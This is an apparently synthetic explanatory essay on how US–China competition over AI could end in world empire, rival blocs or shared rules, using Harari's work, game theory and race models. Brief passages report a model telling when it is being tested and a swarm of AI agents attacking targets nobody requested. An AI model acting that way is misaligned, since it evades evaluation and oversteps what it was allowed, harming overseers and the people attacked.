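# Shared rules, world empire or rival blocs: how competition between states over AI could end

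## The three outcomes and where the distinction comes from

Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to lead in artificial intelligence. States or firms are in an AI race when they speed up AI development for fear that a rival will gain an advantage. In *Nexus*, a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) distinguishes three kinds of international order that such a race could leave behind.

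In a world empire, one political centre controls the important decisions of most other societies, whether or not they stay formally independent. Under fragmentation, the world splits into blocs with separate AI systems, suppliers and rules. Under shared-rules globalism, nations stay independent but cooperate, accepting some common rules and sometimes putting humanity's long-term interests above short-term national gain.

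A mid-sized country whose hospitals, banks and ministries have come to rely on AI would be in a different position under each outcome. Every AI service depends on chips, data centres, models, data and applications. In a world empire, a single foreign centre controls enough of these layers to dictate terms to the country, which has nobody else to buy from. In a fragmented world, the country joins a bloc and takes the bloc's chips, models and rules as a package. Under shared rules, it keeps its own laws and picks its own suppliers, but accepts a few limits that apply to every state, including the strongest.

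### Who leads, and why compute matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems change from year to year, but the leading countries have changed much less. In January 2020 Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, told the World Economic Forum that China and the United States were leading an AI arms race and that most countries were far behind. Late in 2026 the same two are still ahead, with American companies building most of the strongest systems. Much of their advantage lies in compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips working together, and every answer the finished model gives takes more computing. Data centres need land and electricity, and they are subject to the laws of the state where they stand. Data and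 algorithms are easier to move and concentrate. In *Nexus* Harari stresses that data can travel from Malaysia to San Francisco at almost the speed of light, that algorithms take up little room, and that engineers in a single country might end up controlling the algorithms that run the world. A poorer country can download a published model in an afternoon and still lack the machines to run it for its whole population, which gives governments with plenty of compute something to grant or refuse.

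### From walled fortresses to a Silicon Curtain

In a 2018 essay for *The Economist*, *We need a post-liberal order now*, Harari asked what could replace the "global liberal order", his name for the arrangement in which countries cooperate on the basis of common values and let ideas, goods, money and people move fairly freely. He started with this question rather than with AI or a set of three outcomes. Nationalists were attacking that order, he wrote, without a workable plan for the world as a whole, so he went through the plans they might have.

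World conquest was the quickest outcome to deal with, because hardly anyone was proposing it. Several nationalist movements had fantasised about it a century earlier, but nationalists in Russia, Turkey, Italy and China in 2018 had so far not advocated it.

Harari spent longer on a world of "walled-but-friendly fortresses", an idea he associated with Steve Bannon, Viktor Orbán and the British Brexiteers. Each nation would keep its own identity and borders, and all of them would live in peace and trade a little. Harari concedes that this vision is comparatively liberal, since it assumes that no nation should dominate its peers, and nineteenth-century liberals such as Mazzini and Garibaldi wanted much the same thing. But he objects that when the heirs of those liberals broke up the Habsburg Empire, they could find no clear line between Italians and Slovenes, or between Poles and Ukrainians.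 Each nation also wants a little more land, security and prosperity at its neighbours' expense, and without universal values and global organisations, nations cannot agree on rules to settle these conflicts. Harari claims that every attempt to divide the world into clear-cut nations has ended in war and genocide. That is too sweeping, since France and Germany, his own model of two countries that have learnt to trust each other, are still distinct nations. His examples support the narrower claim that separate nations are dangerous to their neighbours when they share no rules.

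The essay also covers a stricter isolationism, in which a strong country closes itself off and leaves the rest of the world to look after itself. Harari argues against this using the example of his own shirt, which was made in China and cost about five dollars. A shirt made entirely with Israeli cotton, machines and oil might have cost ten times as much. No government seriously intends to leave the global trade network, and somebody has to set the rules for that network.

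That left global cooperation, which he thought necessary because no country can deal alone with nuclear war, climate change or technological disruption. He included AI in technological disruption, along with the genetic engineering of babies.

By the time of the Davos speech, AI had become much more central to Harari's argument and had changed his idea of conquest. He recalled that a few countries, including Britain and Japan, industrialised first and went on to conquer and exploit most of the world. He feared that this would happen again, with a few high-tech hubs growing immensely rich while other countries went bankrupt or became "data colonies", places whose data flows to a foreign centre that keeps the wealth and the control. An empire no longer needed a movement that wanted one, as it had in the 2018 essay, but could grow out of a technological lead, whatever the leading country originally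 intended. Harari did not mention rival blocs in the speech. The alternative he gave to cooperation was a return to "the jungle", his word for the long stretch of history in which any two neighbouring countries might plausibly be at war the following year.

Chapter 11 of *Nexus* (September 2024), "The Silicon Curtain: Global Empire or Global Split?", adds rival blocs to the possible outcomes. Harari describes two ways in which computers could upset the present international system. First, because computers make it easier to concentrate information and power in a central hub, a few empires, or perhaps only one, might control the world more tightly than the British or Soviet empires ever did. Second, humanity could split. Each regime has to decide how to keep AI systems in line with human purposes and how far to trust them with power. Regimes that decide differently will build different computer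 networks, and in time it may become hard for these networks, and the people in them, to interact. In his example, Qataris live in an Iranian or Russian network, Tongans in a Chinese one and Tuvaluans in an American one, and they have so little experience in common that they can scarcely communicate.

Here a bloc of several countries drifts away from the others because its technology no longer works with theirs, whereas in the 2018 essay a single nation walled itself off to protect its traditions. This drift can happen even if nobody in the bloc is a nationalist.

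The two dangers in the chapter overlap. Harari's curtain passes between "rival digital empires", so each bloc in a divided world can itself be an empire. Counting the centres of power separates the terms more clearly. In a world empire one centre controls most of the world, while in a fragmented world several do, each closed off from the others. The number of centres matters greatly to small countries. In the early 2020s China and the United States both courted the Pacific island states, and countries with populations from 11,000 (Tuvalu) to 740,000 (Solomon Islands) used the rivalry to extract considerable concessions and aid. If only one centre remained, small countries would lose this leverage. Tight blocs could have nearly the same effect if a country found it too difficult to change sides.

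A centre can also include companies as well as a government. Harari describes the AI race as a contest between teams, each made up of one government and several corporations. Private firms started the race, as they had started the railways, and governments grasped its importance later. The first commercial railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, belonged to a private company. In an empire built on AI, a company's engineers might therefore do much of what colonial officials used to do.

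### The two principles of globalism

The title of Harari's chapter offers a choice between empire and split, and he discusses cooperation only towards the end. In *Nexus*, he uses "globalism" to mean that nations commit to some global rules and accept that the long-term interests of all humans must sometimes come before the short-term interests of a few. The summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, similarly describes shared rules for coexistence and a willingness to put long-term common interests above short-term competitive gains when necessary.

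Both commitments are older than the book. At Davos, Harari defined globalism as "a commitment to some global rules" that regulate relations between nations but leave each nation's character alone, and he offered the football World Cup as a model. He said globalism did not mean a global government, the abandonment of national traditions, or unlimited immigration. He did not present putting common interests first as a separate principle in the speech, but he had come close in the 2018 essay. There he wrote that the national interest should sometimes come first and the interests of humankind at other times, although he tied this to a more demanding hope that people would transfer part of their loyalty to a global identity.

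The commitments require different things. A rule can benefit each side immediately. If two countries agree to warn each other before a risky test, both are safer, and neither has to care about humanity to see the benefit. Putting long-term interests first will often require somebody to give something up now. A government might have to hold back an AI system that would have given it an edge for two or three years, to lower a risk of disaster that it shares with everyone else. The "few" who give something up could be a ministry, a company or a whole nation that is ahead.

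The words "some" and "sometimes" are also important. They make the idea modest enough for a patriot to accept, but they leave open which rules apply, on which occasions, and who decides. Harari faced a version of this difficulty in 2018, when he considered what people should do if their loyalties conflict. He replied that life is difficult and we must deal with it. That may be enough as advice to a voter, but a treaty needs something more definite.

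### Empire, leadership, federation and world government

A state is sovereign when no outside body has the right to overrule it within its own territory. Harari counts about two hundred nation-states, most of them independent only since 1945. But a state can be sovereign in law without having control in practice. It may have a flag, a parliament and a seat at the United Nations while its important decisions are made in another country's capital.

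Political scientists therefore define empire by control. Michael Doyle describes it as a relationship, formal or informal, in which one state controls the effective sovereignty of another political society. A state can gain that control through annexation or by putting pressure on a nominally independent government. In Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright's ideal type of empire, the centre rules each periphery through local intermediaries and strikes a separate bargain with each, while the peripheries have few ties to one another. One province might get low taxes, another troops, and a third the right to keep its prince. This makes resistance harder to organise, because the provinces have different grievances and little contact. An AI empire could work in the same way, offering one country cheap access to models in exchange for its medical records, and another the same access in exchange for a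 military base. Under common rules, by contrast, every party signs the same text and can see what the others have promised.

In leadership by consent, which scholars often call hegemony, a strong state supplies protection, money or technology and has the most influence over the rules. Other states follow because they benefit, and they still run their own affairs. This can resemble empire, but the two differ in what happens when a weaker government refuses to follow. Under hegemony it gets a worse deal on trade or technology, while under empire it can no longer govern. Some cases between the two are hard to classify, such as a country whose public services all run on one foreign supplier's AI.

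Europinion's critical review, *Reflections on Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, finds Harari inconsistent on this point. He cites the decline of war and of military budgets to show that domination is not a law of history, yet the data colonies he describes lose their independence without any fighting. The criticism is fair. Fewer invasions are good evidence that conquest has become rarer, but much weaker evidence about control through money, technology or information. That doesn't mean such control has stayed constant. A definition like Doyle's at least covers both conquest and these other forms of control.

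World government is a separate idea and comes in two forms, a unitary world state and a world federation. One World Trust's article *Is Yuval Harari Really Against Global Democracy and Global Government?* quotes an interview in which Harari calls a "single global government" a bad idea, not merely an unworkable one. In an early version of his book *Sapiens*, he had wondered whether one might be simpler than almost 200 states. The article, which defends the programme of the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, replies that his objection applies to a unitary world state, in which a global government replaces the nations. A world federation would keep the nations and add a layer above them, which would deal only with global issues that lower levels of government cannot handle better. The article's precedent is the United States, which worked better under a federal government than as the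 loose confederation of 1783 to 1789.

The distinction is sound, and Harari's remarks seem to overlook it. But a federation still requires more of states than shared-rules globalism does. A federal government can make laws for its members and enforce them, usually even on members who voted against them, whereas under shared rules each state is bound only by what it has accepted.

| Arrangement | Who has the final say inside a country | What connects it to the others |
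|---|---|---|
| World empire | The imperial centre, on the decisions that matter to it | A separate bargain between the centre and each society |
| Leadership by consent | The national government | Benefits from a leading state, which others may refuse to follow |
| Unitary world government | The world government | One state, with nations as provinces at most |
| World federation | The national government on most matters, the federal government on global ones | Federal law, which the members help to make |
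| Shared-rules globalism | The national government, within the rules it has accepted | The same limited rules for all |
| Fragmentation | The national government or the head of its bloc | Close ties inside a bloc, few or no common rules between blocs |

### No authority above states

Scholars of international relations call the present condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler. No body has both the right and the strength to make the United States or China obey. The term does not imply disorder, as states trade, sign treaties and take disputes to court every day.

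States can be fairly safe even under anarchy. Qatar has only about 300,000 citizens and is the world's third-largest exporter of natural gas. Harari says it would have been quickly conquered in an earlier age, but as of 2024 its much bigger neighbours were leaving it alone. At Davos he said that peace used to mean two countries were not fighting at the moment, while for many pairs, such as France and Germany, it now means that war between them is implausible. This peace rests on habits, interests and agreements rather than a world police force, and governments can let those lapse.

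A unitary world government or a world federation would end anarchy by placing an authority over the states, and a world empire would come close to ending it by leaving only one state with significant power. Shared-rules globalism would leave anarchy in place, because governments that signed common rules on AI would have no higher authority to appeal to if a rival cheated. Each would have to decide for itself whether to trust the others to hold back.

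## Why states race even when they fear the result

Suppose two rival governments both believe that hurried AI development could end in disaster. Neither can see inside the other's laboratories, so neither knows how close the other is to a system that could decide a war. Each has to plan for the possibility that it is behind, so it pushes its companies and agencies to go faster. Testing is one of the easier things to cut, because skipping three months of safety checks lets a model come out three months sooner. When one government speeds up, the other notices the new data centres and the run of strong models, but can't tell whether its rival wants to protect itself or to dominate. It speeds up as well, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

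In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained what drives this loop. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a threat of conquest. He thought the British fleet posed no such threat to Germany, since no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and trade. AI has a similar double use, since a model that finds holes in software helps a state both to patch its own networks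 and to break into a rival's.

States that want only security can therefore still drive each other into competition. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's argument, says he called this process the "spiral model".

### Two states and four outcomes

The table shows the choice facing two states, A and B, each of which can restrain its AI development or race. The first number in each cell is the value of that outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and the argument depends mostly on how they rank.

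| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

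Officials reasoned like this long before game theory, and sometimes they overlooked a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the author favoured building. He never mentioned the case in which neither built. People who discuss AI only in terms of winning, losing and drawing level likewise leave out the case in which nobody races.

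The ranking changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A state might value it that low if it thought a hastily built system was as likely to ruin the state as to serve it, since an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 on average. If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain too, for 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, for 1 rather than 0. Jervis illustrates this ranking with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Each hunter would rather have the stag, but if he expects the others to leave, he will leave first.

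In this second version, assurance is enough to make restraint the better choice. If A puts the chance that B will restrain at *p*, restraining is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraining is better when *p* is above one half. In the original table, no amount of assurance helps, because racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraining. A hotline or an inspection could therefore help a lot in the second version but very little in the original, unless it came with something that changed the payoffs.

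Jervis thinks the fear of restraining alone drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the stag-hunt version, if the value of restraining alone rises from 0 to ½, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will restrain to justify restraint. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

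*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue instead that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

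The original table can produce both results if both states lose an extra *D* in every cell where at least one of them races. If B restrains, A compares 3 with 4 − *D*, and prefers to restrain when *D* is above 1. If B races, A compares −*D* with 1 − *D*, and prefers to race however large *D* is, because it faces the disaster either way. A large shared danger therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A should then restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is above 1/*D*, so when *D* is 10, any chance above one in ten is enough. But if A is certain that B will race, it still has no reason to stop. This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer adds to the danger, the case for restraint is stronger.

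### Why a promise is hard to believe

If both states would gain from restraint, they ought to be able to agree on it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about war. War harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, and a good theory has to explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon grants that the security dilemma may well foster arms races but argues that it does not, by itself, explain war.

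The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI. In its example, a state called Strongland has an 80% chance of defeating its neighbour, Weakville. If the prize is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10, Strongland expects 70 from fighting and Weakville expects 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than a war would.

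Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to make such a deal. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to misrepresent them. A state that is behind in AI may exaggerate its progress to get better terms, and one that is ahead may hide its best model to avoid provoking others. Since each side knows the other has these motives, they can't settle who is stronger or more resolved just by talking.

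The other obstacle is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to fighting, but if one would later gain by breaking it, the other has no reason to rely on it. A government that promises to slow its AI development keeps its chips, engineers and unfinished models, and could start again quickly. Jervis adds that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors. If the parties expect to face the same choice many times, the prospect of retaliation can make a promise more believable. But a state may not count on a second round if it expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem is the more serious of the two obstacles, and that there is a significant risk that one state would attack before another could complete a superintelligent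 system.

### How much safety a racer gives up

The table shows racing as a yes-or-no decision, but a developer can cut a few precautions or nearly all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice with *n* teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

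Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution gains a team 1 point, which is decisive if capabilities run from 0 to ½ but much less useful if they run from 0 to 10.

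The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The team is better off by *s* × *e* if it wins than if another team does, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

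In the other two cases, the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level that rises with *x*. If every team's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on the gap, Δ, between its capability and the second team's. The results below use *k* for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
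| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ ≥ *en* | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*k*, or 1 if *x* ≥ *k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*; *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *k* |
| Everybody's | Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ ≥ *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *e* |

With two teams, the maximum enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, because µ equals *en* and both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, *k* is 2, so a weak team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and a strong one with 1.5 chooses 0.75. The overall risk is 4/12. If both capabilities are public, the risk rises to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12.

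Teams that don't know their own capability are careful here because they might be well ahead and have a safe win to lose. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind. In this example, a leader ahead by 0.3 has a safety level of only 0.3.

The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases.

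| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and going from two teams to five raises it sharply in these examples. But more teams can slightly reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. Knowing nothing is always safest, but when enmity and µ are both low, full openness can be safer than private knowledge, as the last row shows.

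Nobody can measure *e* or µ for the United States and China, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single race with no second chance, between teams that cannot make agreements. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects as ways to lower enmity or reduce the number of teams. They admit that secrecy, which often makes the race safer in the model, gets in the way of trust. Facts about a rival's strength can make a race more reckless, but by Fearon's argument, rivals who hide their strength find it harder to reach the agreement that would end the race. The model does not cover evidence that a rival is taking its promised precautions.

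### Whether there is a race at all

In Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), the host's edited report of a talk, Harari recalls asking people at leading companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, why they were in such a hurry to develop AI. Some said they wanted to slow down but couldn't, because their competitors would win and the most ruthless would rule the world. When he asked whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they were developing, they said yes. Harari finds this alarming because people have no practice in trusting such machines, whereas they have been learning to trust one another for thousands of years.

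The two answers are less contradictory than Harari suggests. A developer can test and retrain its own model, but it can't do that to a competitor. Tests have become less reassuring, though. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that researchers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. In the table, a developer that trusts its model too much will value racing alone at 4 when it may be worth 2 or less. Harari's account is good evidence that some developers feel trapped, but much weaker evidence about whether their rivals are as ruthless as they fear.

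Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2025 that the story of an AI race between states is partly false and self-fulfilling. A government can overestimate its rival's effort and speed up in response, which gives the rival a reason to speed up too.

Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The second objection can change A's best choice in the original table. Suppose B copies A's choice with probability *q*. Restraining is then worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 4 − 3*q*, so A should restrain if *q* is above two thirds, even though racing alone is still worth 4. B can copy A only if it can see what A is doing and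 has time to respond.

AI companies are clearly racing each other. Rodriguez writes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Despite this pressure, OpenAI later paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests.

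ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. On this estimate, China is advancing quickly partly because the United States is. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and can also copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved.

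President Trump answered proposals for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the winner would have to lead in, by how much, and for how long. If a narrow lead in models does not bring domination, racing while the other side holds back is worth less than advocates of racing assume, and the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than they think. The competition is real by late 2026, but that does not show that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

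### Developers who want to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

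Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his own appeal for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their systems safer.

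Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to do this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could provide some of the assurance needed in a stag hunt, at least between companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei expects the third step to be considerably harder, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators.

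Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader does gain if everyone slows down and keeps their places. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller than Amodei claims. Altman's agreement also suggests that a slowdown would not benefit Anthropic alone.

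The conflict of interest is sharper between countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws with speed limits on AI that improves itself but still rejects a pause, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The chip limits would make Washington feel safe slowing down by worsening China's position, which is the security dilemma again. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse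 any deal that puts it permanently in second place.

The United States might not have to wait for a deal before slowing down. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap. If so, restraining alone is worth more than 0 to the leader. If it were worth more than 1, and racing alone were worth only 2, the leader would do best to restrain whatever its rival did. The argument does not apply to China, which is behind and has no rival advancing by copying its work.

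Much also depends on whether research slows down or only public releases do. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Chinese officials would then have to guess how strong the unreleased American models were, and they would have good reason to guess high.

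## How a lead in AI could become control over other countries

If a country such as the United States or China won the AI race, it would have better models than any other country. It could sell them, and its armed forces might find uses for them, but better models alone would not give it control over other governments. Short of war, it could gain that control by drawing the world's data to itself, by outgrowing all other economies, or by supplying services that other countries can't do without and threatening to withdraw them.

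### Data as a raw material

In chapter 11 of *Nexus*, Harari compares data with the raw materials that colonies shipped to industrial powers. Egypt sent cotton to Britain and bought back high-end textiles, and Malaya supplied rubber for the tyres of cars made in Coventry. The most profitable industries stayed in the imperial power. Harari expects data for AI to follow the same pattern. Self-driving cars require records of traffic and accidents, and medical AI requires records of genes and illnesses. If those records come from a hundred countries but the finished products come from one, that country keeps most of the profit.

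Harari concludes that a single hub could hold nearly all the world's data and algorithms, because they are not tied to a place. Industrial empires had to leave some of their wealth in the provinces. Britain, for example, could not move Egypt's fields to Lancashire, or fit all the world's oil wells and mills there.

Harari also thinks a data colony would lose its political independence. He had said at Davos that anyone with enough data can control a country without sending soldiers. He asks readers to imagine that in twenty years somebody in Beijing or San Francisco has the whole personal history of every politician, journalist, colonel and chief executive in their country, including the illnesses, affairs and bribes. The holder would not need to publish anything, since a minister who suspected that such a file existed might vote the way the holder wanted.

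The sociologist Nick Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias developed the idea of data colonialism before Harari's book, notably in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), and focused more on companies than on states. In their account, platforms treat the details of daily life as a resource they are free to take, much as colonisers treated land. This happens to people in rich countries as well as poor ones. Harari's version is about territory, with some countries giving data and others receiving it, so it has more to do with empire. Couldry and Mejias better explain why data accumulates in a few places even when no government has planned it.

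The comparison with cotton is imperfect because data can be copied. Egypt no longer had the cotton it shipped, but if a foreign company copies a hospital's records, the hospital still has them and can train a model on them or license them to someone else. The country loses secrecy immediately, but it loses the income only if it lacks the chips and engineers to use the data itself. Governments can also interrupt the flow of data. India banned TikTok, WeChat and many other Chinese apps in 2020, and China blocks Facebook and YouTube. Algorithms take up little room and move easily, so a hub such as San Francisco can collect them from around the world, but they are hard to keep there because they are also easy to publish or steal.

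### Outgrowing everyone else

Harari asked his Davos audience what would happen to developing economies once it was cheaper to make textiles or cars in California than in Mexico. Mexico would then lose its customers, whatever happened to its data. Tom Davidson considers a more extreme economic outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. If the leading country grew its economy until it produced nearly everything, that country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

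If a country produced 26% of world output, roughly the American share, and AI raised its growth to 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output after about four and a half years and reach 90% after about 14. The ratio of its output to everyone else's would start at 26/74, or about 0.35, and rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year.

If the other countries get the same technology after a delay and then also grow at 30%, the shares stop changing from that point. With a one-year delay, the leader's share stops at about 31%. With a four-month delay, it stops at about 27.5%, a barely noticeable gain. The table gives the leader's final share for longer delays and faster growth, with the rest of the world growing at 3% until it gets the technology.

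| Leader's yearly growth | Others match it after 4 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 52.9% |
| 100% (output doubles) | 30.5% | 40.6% | 90.7% |
| 900% (output grows tenfold) | 42.8% | 77.3% | over 99.9% |

A lead of a few months would matter very little if output grew 30% a year, but a great deal if it grew tenfold in a year. Davidson thinks it plausible that, at the limits of technology, an economy's machines and its supply of mental labour could both double within weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

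The calculation may also overstate the leader's advantage, because it assumes that latecomers only match the leader's growth. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. If latecomers grew at 40% after their one-year delay while the leader stayed at 30%, the leader's share would fall back to 26% in a little over three years.

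Davidson's own argument doesn't depend on one country having a better technology than the rest. At present, growth is roughly exponential: if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. With AI that can do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson plots this with the equation

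Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is the same for every country. A country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so an economy half as large again grows half as fast again.

If two economies start at 60 and 40 and *k* is 0.001, the first initially grows at 6% a year and the second at 4%. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67. After sixteen years they are 1,500 and 111, and the larger economy has 93% of the total. Its output becomes infinite under the equation within another year, so some real limit would have to slow its growth before then.

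Davidson then raises several objections to his own argument. One is that the United States could not do this alone with a quarter of world output, because the other countries could trade among themselves and grow together as a bloc with the remaining three quarters. A country or bloc needs to start with more than half. He thinks AI might take the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. By his figures, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

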